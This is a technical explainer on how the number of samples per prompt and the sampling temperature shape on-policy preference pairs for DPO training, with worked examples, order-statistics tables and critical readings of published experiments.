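# How the number of samples per prompt and the sampling temperature affect on-policy preference data

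## How preference pairs are sampled from the model being trained

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. By then the model has gone through pre-training on a large body of text, which teaches it to continue documents, and usually supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, which teaches it to follow instructions. Comparisons add judgments that are hard to write down as rules, such as that one explanation is clearer than another or that a refusal was needless.

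The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number meant to represent human preference. Lambert describes that number as at best a proxy for the real objective.

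Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so in many pipelines the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt and an existing reward model scores them. The scores determine which answer counts as better. These data are called on-policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where the policy is the model being trained. Answers from another model or from people are off-policy.

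Two settings affect on-policy data before training begins. The number of samples per prompt, n, is how many answers the model writes for each prompt before selection. The sampling temperature, T, controls how random each answer is. In published experiments, n ranges from 1 to 400.

### One prompt from start to finish

For example, with n = 5 and the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", the model writes five answers independently at the same temperature, so only the random draws differ. If the reward model scores them 1.9, 1.1, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, the answer with 1.9 becomes the chosen answer and the one with −0.6 the rejected answer. Together with the prompt, they form a preference pair, here a best-versus-worst pair with a reward margin of 2.5. The reward spread, which is the standard deviation of the five scores, is about 0.9. The pipeline discards the three middle answers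 and repeats the process for every prompt before training the model on the pairs.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, treat this as the conventional recipe and note that five samples per prompt already bring significant gains in practice. Most of these pipelines train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which was introduced with a different procedure. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had the starting model write two answers per prompt and people say which they preferred. Two answers already form a pair and only need to be ranked, but a pool of five or fifty also requires choosing which two to keep, and that choice is based on the reward model's scores.

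Developers can generate pairs and train on them once, or repeat the process. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the repeated version, online DPO, in which developers train on the current pairs, use the resulting model as the new starting model, and generate fresh pairs for the next round. In a single pass, every answer comes from the model as it was before training, so the data match the model slightly less well as its weights change, though most people still call the data on-policy.

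### What DPO does with a pair

Rafailov and colleagues began with the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer y to a prompt x the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), where r is the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

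Solved for the reward, that equation makes r equal to β times the log of a ratio (the best model's probability of the answer over the reference model's) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term is impractical to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But the standard Bradley–Terry model of preference needs only differences. It puts the probability that one answer beats another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and in the difference the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reinforcement learning and no reward model during training. For one pair, with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, it is:

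$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model under training and π_ref the reference model. Each of the two terms inside the bracket is an implicit reward: β times the log of how much more, or less, probable training has made that answer. A gradient step raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the size of the step carries the weight

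$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The weight is large when the model under training has the pair in the wrong order and small once the order is right.

At the first step the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training later moves the log ratio to +5 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards become 0.5 and −1.5, and the weight falls to σ(−2), about 0.12. If the log ratios were instead −5 and +15, the weight would be about 0.88.

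The DPO loss does not include the reward model's score, which is used only to choose the two texts and label one of them y_w. A pair with a reward margin of 0.1 and a pair with a margin of 5 therefore both start with weight 0.5. This is easy to miss because papers often write r for both the reward model's score and the implicit reward. So n and T can affect a model trained with DPO only through the texts that end up in the pairs. If a wide margin helps, it is because the two texts differ in ways the model can learn from, or because the label is more likely to be right.

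In a theoretical analysis by Kim and colleagues, one gradient step raises the probability of an answer if its true chance of beating its rivals in the data is higher than the current model implies, and lowers it if that chance is lower. An answer that never occurs in the data gets no update, so a model that handles some region of answers badly will continue to do so if no samples come from that region.

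I would not take the theorem literally for a real network, and neither do Kim and colleagues. It treats answers as separate objects, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. When Kim and colleagues trained for one step on a single pair, an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability. On a larger dataset, many of the chosen answers lost probability, a known oddity of DPO called likelihood displacement. In practice, though, DPO still gets its direct evidence from the answers that were sampled.

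### Temperature and the tail of bad tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a number, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature enters as a divisor. In the form that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give it, token i with logit u_i has probability

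$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The temperature T changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their ranking. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so all n samples become the same answer and can't form a preference pair. As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely and the output becomes random noise.

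The three-token example makes high temperatures look safer than they are, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. If a step has one sensible continuation with logit 18 and 50,000 senseless ones with logit 0, the senseless tokens have a combined probability of 0.08% at T = 1, 1.5% at T = 1.2, and 23% at T = 1.5. Over an answer of 300 such steps, the chance of sampling at least one senseless token is about 20% at T = 1 and 99% at T = 1.2. The example is artificial, since real logits take many values, but it shows why a modest-looking increase in temperature can make a long answer incoherent.

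Holtzman and colleagues called this mass of individually improbable tokens the unreliable tail and blamed it for the incoherence of text sampled directly from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One bad token can also make the tokens after it worse. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, demonstrated this with a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. After they mixed in a little uniform noise, the text turned to nonsense as soon as a word came from outside the set that the original model allowed. The model had not been trained on the resulting context, so its next predictions were also poor, and the errors compounded.

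The usual remedy is truncation. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and T = 1 in the three-token example, the first two tokens add up to 0.91, so top-p drops the third and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that truncation by discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text.

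Truncation reduces variety. Hewitt and colleagues pointed out that GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after an opening "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation, including good ones. Top-p also becomes less effective at removing senseless tokens as the temperature rises, if the software applies temperature first, as it commonly does. In the example with 50,000 senseless tokens, p = 0.95 removes all of them at T = 1.2, because the sensible token alone has more than 95% of the probability. At T = 1.5 the sensible token has only 76%, so top-p keeps some 39,000 senseless tokens to reach 95%. A reported temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the top-p setting.

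Only sampling at T = 1 with no truncation produces answers with exactly the probabilities the model assigns them. At T = 0.8, which Xiao and colleagues used to generate their data, likely answers appear too often and unusual ones too rarely. The DPO loss normally uses the model's probabilities without temperature scaling, so data sampled at 0.8 are on-policy only in the loose sense that they come from the model being trained.

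### Why extra samples bring shrinking returns

The difference in reward between the best of 200 answers and the best of five depends on how the reward scores for a prompt are distributed. A normal distribution is a convenient assumption and is adequate as a first model. Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores of 400 answers to each of two random prompts, under two reward models, and approximated them with a normal curve. Two prompts are a small sample, though, and the same paper says that reward scores are often skewed or clustered.

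The best of n independent draws from a normal distribution then lies, on average, a(n) standard deviations above the mean. There is no simple exact formula for a(n), so the values below come from a University of Washington table for n up to 20 and from a curve fitted in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* for 100 and 200. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the worst draw lies, on average, as far below the mean as the best lies above it. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) notes that the expected gap between them is 2a(n) standard deviations.

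| Samples per prompt | a(n), in standard deviations | Best-to-worst gap | Sampling cost relative to n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.73 | 4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.02 | 20 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.49 | 40 |

Increasing the number of samples per prompt from five to ten raises the expected best score by 0.38 standard deviations, while increasing it from 100 to 200 raises it by only 0.24. Between five and 200 samples, the number of answers to generate and score grows 40-fold, but the gap between the best and worst scores grows only 2.4-fold.

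Raising the expected maximum takes many more samples the higher it already is. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of n samples as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which agrees with the table to within 0.01 at n = 100 and n = 200. By that formula, an expected maximum three standard deviations above the mean takes roughly 450 samples, and four standard deviations takes about 18,000.

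Each additional sample helps less because it must beat every earlier one to improve the best reward, and the nth sample has a 1 in n chance of doing so. This holds for any continuous distribution, but the size of the improvement depends on the distribution, and for some prompts the rewards are far from normally distributed. For example, if the model gets an arithmetic problem right one time in ten, five samples contain a right answer 41% of the time and twenty samples 88% of the time. If the reward model reliably scores right answers high and wrong ones low, extra samples help a lot until a right answer appears and add almost nothing afterwards.

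The table also shows that, with best-versus-worst pairs, increasing n raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. An experiment that increases n for such pairs therefore can't show which change produced the result.

### One formula for both settings

The general rule for a normal distribution is that the expected maximum equals the mean plus a(n) standard deviations. Temperature changes the mean score and the spread of the scores; the number of samples changes a(n). So, for a given prompt,

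$$\text{expected best reward} = \text{mean}(T) + a(n) \times \text{spread}(T)$$

A higher temperature typically lowers the average score, because more of the answers contain something odd, and widens the spread, because the answers differ more. Whether the expected score of the best answer rises or falls depends on the number of samples, n. As an invented example, suppose the scores have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 at a low temperature, and a mean of −0.3 and a spread of 1.2 at a higher one. With five samples, the expected best score is 1.16 at the low temperature and −0.3 + 1.2 × 1.16 = 1.10 at the higher one. With 100 samples, it is 2.51 at the low temperature and 2.71 at the higher one.

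The higher temperature is better when a(n) exceeds the loss in mean divided by the gain in spread, which here is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Since a(9) is 1.485 and a(10) is 1.539, this happens at ten or more samples. A temperature tuned at n = 5 may well be wrong for n = 100.

The rejected answer's expected score follows the same formula with a minus sign, so both effects of temperature lower it. It drops from −1.16 to −1.70 at n = 5, and from −2.51 to −3.31 at n = 100. The reward margin widens by a fifth at every n, even at n = 5, where the chosen answer gets worse, so a wider margin doesn't prove that the data is better.

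The formula predicts only the reward model's score for the answer that goes into the pair, and that score can be wrong, especially at the extremes. It does not predict how good the model will be after training, because the DPO loss does not contain the score. I find the formula most useful for showing that two careful experiments on temperature may disagree because they used different values of n.

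### How researchers measure the result

Most experiments in this area evaluate the trained model on one of two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions from several domains. The trained model answers each one, and a strong language model acts as judge, comparing the answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, with 500 harder prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

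Judge models tend to favour long answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on its own answers for two rounds, and its answers became 29% longer. The plain win rate rose from 24.5% to 50.6%, but the LC win rate rose only from 24.6% to 44.5%. The original Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, so longer answers may account for part of any gain there.

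Win rates are also noisy. If each question is scored as a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points on 805 questions and 2.2 points on 500. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a one-point difference between two values of n, with one training run each, is weak evidence that either value is better. Both benchmarks also consist mainly of single-turn chat questions. The judge may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model that picked the training pairs, which would inflate the win rate for the whole method.

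Evaluation also uses a sampling temperature, which is easy to confuse with the one used to generate training answers. Xiao and colleagues generated training answers at 0.8 for all their models, but tested some of the trained models at 0.8, one at 0.7 and one at 0.5. Only the temperature used to generate the training answers affects the preference pairs.

### When the model's own answers are the wrong data

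On-policy data are worth having for many models, but not all. Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared on-policy pairs with static pairs, which other models had written for a fixed dataset. Both kinds used prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback and were labelled by the same preference model. The table gives the change in LC win rate after one round of DPO.

| Model | LC win rate before | Change with on-policy pairs | Change with static pairs |
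|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | +9.45 | +3.14 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.12 | +5.58 | +12.65 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.81 | −1.60 | +0.16 |

On-policy data improved Llama-3 three times as much as static data did, but it improved Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning at that point, less than half as much. The Phi-2 figures are so small that I would read them as showing no clear effect from either kind of data. But after Zephyr had trained for one round on static data, a second round with on-policy data added 12.51 points, while a second round with static data added 3.00.

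Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, the model still lacks the intended preferences and gains most from varied answers, whichever model wrote them. In the second, it can already produce good answers and gains most from high-quality ones. To separate the effect of variety from that of authorship, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the static pairs but less varied. These pairs added only 5.41 points when used in the first round, about the same as Zephyr's own answers, but 8.55 when used in the second. This is decent evidence that the gains don't depend only on which model wrote the answers, though it comes from one model on one benchmark.

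The paper also offers a test of which stage a model is in that takes little compute. For each prompt, the test compares the model's own two answers with the two static ones, using the preference model to determine which source rates higher overall. The resulting score was 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2, where a score above 0.5 suggests using on-policy data. The test was wrong at least once. Zephyr scored 0.58 after a first round of training on its own answers, but static pairs then improved it by 8.52 points, compared with 5.46 for on-policy pairs.

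For a weak model, a larger n or a higher T may not close the gap, because both settings can only bring out answers to which the model already gives some probability. If a really good answer turns up once in 10,000 draws, a pool of 200 samples will contain one for about 2% of prompts. For the other 98%, even the best answer in the pool will not be a really good one.

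## Small sample counts, from Llama 2 to a 2026 test of one to seven

### Llama 2's reward curves

To train Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, Meta's researchers drew many answers per prompt and used them for rejection sampling, not preference pairs. They scored the answers with a reward model and fine-tuned the chat model on only the highest-scoring one for each prompt, much as in supervised fine-tuning. They sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on its answers, which were off-policy for those models.

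To see how much they could gain from more samples, the researchers plotted the maximum and median reward among N answers, for N from 1 to 100, averaged over their training prompts. The maximum rose with N, while the median stayed flat. This fits the formula relating n and T, where n appears only in a(n), so more samples improve the best answer but not the typical one. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the first ten samples give about 60% of the gain from a hundred.

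The curves show the reward of the selected answer before any training on it. Meta's researchers called the gap between the maximum and median reward a potential gain, and a model fine-tuned on its best answers may realise only part of it. The reward also didn't measure everything they cared about. The third version of the model, trained only on the best answers of the second, got worse at writing poems that rhyme, so the researchers added the best answers of all earlier versions to the training data.

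They also plotted the maximum-reward curves at several temperatures, for the model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best temperature shifted as training went on, so they concluded that it needs readjusting.

The shift likely occurs because RLHF concentrates probability on fewer answers. This shrinks the reward spread at T = 1, and a higher temperature restores it. The concentration also reduces the risk of sampling senseless tokens at higher temperatures. In the earlier example of one sensible token against 50,000 senseless ones, a gap of 18 logits gave the senseless tokens 1.5% of the probability at T = 1.2. If training widened the gap to 23, they would get 0.02% at the same temperature.

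The formula implies that the best temperature rises with n, so it should be lower for five samples than for ten, though the formula alone doesn't determine by how much. A pipeline that samples five answers at 0.8 is therefore consistent with Meta's finding. The two also treat incoherent answers differently. Rejection sampling discards them, so they only waste compute, but in a best-versus-worst pair an incoherent answer is likely to become the rejected one, and the model trains on it.

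### How eight and then five samples became usual

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a recipe for online preference training, intended for open-source developers to reproduce. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, which they had fine-tuned themselves, over three rounds. In each round the model generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, four at T = 1.0 and four at T = 0.7, without truncation. A reward model ranked the eight, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO. The paper elsewhere gives 16 answers per prompt, so the count is not quite certain. The LC win rate was 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset and 31.3% after the three rounds. The last two differed in several ways besides sample count, so the 8.8-point gain does not isolate the effect of sampling eight answers.

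The case for drawing several samples came from the theory of exploration, in which the two answers in a pair should differ as much as possible while both remain plausible for the current model. Best-of-n sampling keeps the answers plausible because it can make any one answer at most n times as probable as before. Dong and colleagues cite the corresponding bound on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence between best-of-n and the model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.20 for eight samples and 3.62 for a hundred. The actual divergence is usually far smaller.

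The amount of computation also influenced the design. The team had trained a preference model too, which compares two answers directly and did better on reasoning. But a reward model can rank eight answers with only eight scores, while comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons.

Mixing two temperatures probably affects the rejected answer more than the chosen one. In the invented example used earlier, the cooler answers have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the hotter ones have a mean of −0.3 and a spread of 1.2. With four samples, a(4) is 1.03, so the expected values of the best answers are close, at 1.03 for the cooler half and 0.94 for the hotter half. The expected values of the worst answers are further apart, at −1.03 and −1.54. Under these assumptions, the chosen answer can come from either half, while the rejected one comes mostly from the hotter half.

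*SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, popularized drawing five samples per prompt at T = 0.8. The paper introduced a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. In its experiments on instruction-tuned models, each model generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt in a single round. PairRM, a small ranking model, scored the answers, and the highest and lowest formed the pair. Plain DPO on these pairs raised the LC win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 26.0% to 40.3% and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 26.8%.

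Meng, Xia and Chen wanted to compare nine training methods, so it made sense to hold n constant. They encouraged later researchers to use the same settings to make comparisons fairer. Many did, and five became a convention even though it had not been tuned. Meng, Xia and Chen did try ranking the answers with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, which improved the results significantly.

Ready-made data helped make five samples per prompt a convention. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took its on-policy answers for Gemma-2 and Llama-3 from two public datasets and used five samples per prompt for every kind of data it compared. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also used five samples and best-versus-worst pairs, and cited *SimPO* among the evidence that as few as five are enough for significant gains. Using five samples is common but not universal.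 Kim and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt in their online DPO experiments.

One good reason to draw more than two samples per prompt is that reward models are less accurate when two answers are close in quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with human annotators on 80.7% of pairs when they had rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Two random answers to a prompt are often close, and a larger pool widens the gap between the best and worst, so pairing those two should reduce mislabelling. If answer scores are normally distributed, going from two samples to five widens the gap by about 70% as much as going from two to eight.

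### One, three, five and seven samples

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, directly varied the number of samples per prompt. They studied Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method that treats alignment as a game between two models and aims for a model that no rival beats more than half the time. Unlike a reward model, this approach allows for circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The practical version trains with the ordinary DPO loss over several rounds but differs from standard DPO in how it builds the preference pairs.

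In each round, the model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) writes n answers per prompt at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95. GPT-4o adds one answer, which the paper calls the gold response, and then rates all n + 1 answers together from 0 to 6. Each answer rated 5 or higher is paired, as the chosen answer, with every answer rated at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the model's answer beat GPT-4o's. One prompt can yield many pairs or none. Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds for each value of n. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o also wrote the baseline answers and judged the comparisons. Before the first round, the model had an LC win rate of 31.71% under this protocol.

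| Samples per prompt | LC win rate | Plain win rate | Selected pairs | Pairs that include GPT-4o's answer | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.90% | 39.68% | 6,733 | 100% | 3,251 |
| 3 | 45.96% | 41.37% | 28,346 | 73% | 2,700 |
| 5 | 43.90% | 41.77% | 68,524 | 51% | 5,324 |
| 7 | 44.15% | 38.75% | 68,819 | 34% | 3,116 |

All four models gained 12 to 14 points in LC win rate, with no trend in n. The plain win rate showed no trend either, and was highest at five samples and lowest at seven. At face value, one sample per prompt works as well as seven and takes a fraction of the compute.

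That reading leaves out the extra answer from GPT-4o. One sample cannot form a pair, so every pair in the one-sample run compares the model's answer with GPT-4o's. That run therefore has two candidates per prompt, one of them written by a stronger model. When Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's answers from the five-sample procedure, the LC win rate fell from 43.90% to 36.97%, a drop more than three times the whole range of win rates between one and seven samples. Because GPT-4o supplies a good answer to most prompts, fewer samples from the model are needed to find one.

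The number of pairs also grew tenfold. Each round went through its pairs once in batches of 32, so the one-sample run made roughly 200 weight updates from newly selected pairs and the seven-sample run made more than 2,000. The share of pairs with a GPT-4o answer fell from all of them to a third. The extra training could have helped while the smaller share of GPT-4o answers hurt, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The experiment can't separate them, and Tsai and colleagues warn that the sweep does not isolate one factor.

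With seven samples instead of five, GPT-4o's answer can be paired with 40% more answers per prompt, yet the number of pairs that include it fell by a third, from 35,145 to 23,205. Something besides n must have differed between the two runs, possibly the rating step, since GPT-4o had to rate eight answers in one query instead of six and the pipeline discards any reply with a missing score. Average ratings hardly changed across the four runs, at about 5.8 to 5.9 for chosen answers and 3.4 for rejected ones, because the thresholds largely fix them. More samples therefore gave more pairs with about the same rating gap, whereas in a best-versus-worst recipe they would have given the same number of pairs with a wider gap.

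Noise alone could also account for the range of 2.1 points. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once. Their main run also used five samples and the full procedure, but with a separate configuration, and scored 45.32%, 1.4 points above the five-sample run in the table. In another setup, Xiao, Kim and colleagues repeated one recipe three times on different random subsets of easier prompts. The LC win rates for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, were 28.15%, 29.61% and 30.83%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Tsai and colleagues used, the three results were within 0.8 points of one another. The test of one to seven samples makes a large effect of n unlikely in this pipeline, but an effect of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

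### A plateau at five samples

Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples per prompt, n, and paired the best sample with the worst. Performance rose with n at first and then levelled off, and they judged five samples the best balance between performance and compute. They also tested their own method, in which a stronger model writes the first few tokens of each answer. It performed better than on-policy data at every n, and with two samples it did about as well as on-policy data with five.

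That last comparison allows a rough estimate of the effect. With five samples on Gemma-2-9B, on-policy pairs gave an LC win rate of 68.4%, and pairs from their method gave 71.9%. If their method reaches about 68.4% with two samples, going from two to five adds roughly 3.5 points. Xiao, Ye and colleagues also found a jump between two and five samples in *Finding the Sweet Spot*.

Suppose performance rises in proportion to the score gap between the best and worst samples. If scores are normally distributed, the average gap widens by 1.20 standard deviations from two samples to five, by 0.38 from five to seven, and by 0.75 from five to ten. If going from two samples to five adds 3.5 points, then going from five to seven would add 1.1 and going from five to ten would add 2.2. With 805 questions and one training run per setting, gains of that size are hard to distinguish from a plateau. A curve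 that flattens after five samples could therefore reflect either a real limit or a slow continued rise, and only tests with much larger n could show which.

The training settings may also contribute to the flattening. For on-policy data, Wang and colleagues used the hyperparameters that Meng, Xia and Chen recommended, which came from work with five samples per prompt. The two responses in a pair differ more when they come from a larger pool, so a different learning rate or β might suit those pairs better.

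The plateau suggests that sampling more than five answers per prompt is probably not worthwhile with this model, this reward model and best-versus-worst pairs, but it doesn't show that larger pools contain nothing better. A developer with 20 answers could always pick five at random and take the best and worst of those, which would reproduce the five-sample data exactly. So performance can't fall as n grows under the best possible rule for picking pairs, and if it stalls or falls under a fixed rule, the rule is the first thing to check.

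A weakness of best-versus-worst pairing is that a larger n makes the chosen answer better and the rejected answer worse. The better chosen answer may help, but the model may learn less from the worse rejected answer because it would seldom write anything so poor. A pool of 20 also contains answers about as poor as the worst of five, and pairing one of them with the best of the 20 would improve the chosen answer without making the rejected one worse.

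Improving the chosen answer does not always help, however. Xiao, Kim and colleagues tried it on the prompts where the model's answers had the lowest average reward, taking the chosen answer from 20 samples. This did not improve Tulu-3-8B-SFT's performance on AlpacaEval 2, and neither did taking the chosen answers from a more capable model, Llama-3-70B. Dropping the hardest prompts worked better.

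## Five to 400 samples per prompt with best-versus-worst pairs

Tests with up to seven samples can't show whether the gains stop or just become too small to detect on noisy benchmarks. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues kept the usual best-versus-worst pairs but raised the number of samples per prompt to 200, and to 400 for one model. Five samples were enough for most of the gain, and one of the four models did worse with hundreds of samples than with five.

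### Four models and one recipe

The four models have seven or eight billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 are chat models, used as released. The other two are the pre-trained models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, after supervised fine-tuning on dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. Xiao and colleagues did this fine-tuning before DPO, but still call these two the base models.

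Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts at T = 0.8, ArmoRM scored the answers, and each prompt supplied one pair. Training with DPO made one pass over the pairs in batches of 128, so increasing the number of samples per prompt, n, doesn't change the number of pairs or weight updates. This design isolates the effect of n much better than the test of one to seven samples with GPT-4o, where the number of pairs grew tenfold along with n. The table gives length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

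| Model | Before DPO | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 7.50% | 10.69% | 16.58% | 16.82% |
| Mistral-7B base | 6.90% | 15.12% | 16.03% | 15.86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75% | 31.86% | 45.23% | 43.11% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63% | 21.97% | 30.96% | 33.49% |

Going from two samples to five improved every model's score, by 13.4 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 0.9 for the Mistral base model. Going from five to 200 left the two base models' scores unchanged, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's by 2.1 points and raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's by 2.5. For the four models together, "no improvement" is a better description than the decline reported in the paper's abstract. A decline does fit Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the later part of the curve for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which rose slightly before falling back.

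The paper's results for 400 samples almost certainly contain a copying error. They list Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training at 16.58%, with a plain win rate of 11.29%, which are exactly the figures for the Llama base model after training on five samples. The paper's separate list of baselines gives 23.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so measuring from 16.58% overstates every gain by about seven points.

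### The curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The most complete results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the expected difference between the best and worst scores if scores are normally distributed.

| Samples per prompt | LC win rate | Best-to-worst gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.86% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 45.23% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 46.88% | 3.7 |
| 60 | 42.98% | 4.6 |
| 200 | 43.11% | 5.5 |
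| 400 | 42.01% | 5.9 |

Going from five samples to 20 widens the gap slightly more than going from two to five does. If performance rose in proportion to the gap, those extra samples should have added about 16 points, but they added 1.7. So the plateau that Wang and colleagues found at five samples is probably real for best-versus-worst pairs, rather than a steady rise hidden by noise.

The fall after 20 samples is less certain. The difference between 46.88% and 42.98% could be partly luck, because the standard error is almost two points and Xiao and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. But the runs at 60, 200 and 400 samples all scored between 42% and 43.2%, and three unlucky runs are less likely than one. The plain win rate also fell, from 47.86% at five samples to 42.04% at 400, so the length correction did not cause the drop.

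Almost all of the loss comes between 20 and 60 samples, and going from 60 to 400 adds at most another point. Any explanation has to account for why the loss is concentrated in that range, as well as why it occurs at all.

### Seven reward positions and 21 pairings

Xiao and colleagues fixed the pool at 200 answers per prompt and varied which two they paired to separate the effect of improving the chosen answer from that of worsening the rejected one.

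For each prompt, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 200 scores. They then picked the answers with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, and added the worst and best answers in the pool. For one prompt they plotted, ArmoRM's scores had a mean of 0.166 and a standard deviation of 0.004, so the μ − 2σ answer was the one scoring closest to 0.158. The seven positions make 21 possible pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always the chosen one. For each of four starting models, they built one dataset per kind of pair and trained one model on it, which took 84 training runs in total.

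These are the LC win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. It scored 23.75% before training.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 25.42 | 32.22 | 37.72 | 39.20 | 42.63 | 43.11 |
| μ − 2σ | | 29.58 | 38.79 | 44.94 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| μ − σ | | | 31.34 | 43.71 | 47.73 | 47.79 |
| μ | | | | 36.00 | 47.81 | 47.69 |
| μ + σ | | | | | 34.63 | 38.14 |
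| μ + 2σ | | | | | | 25.94 |

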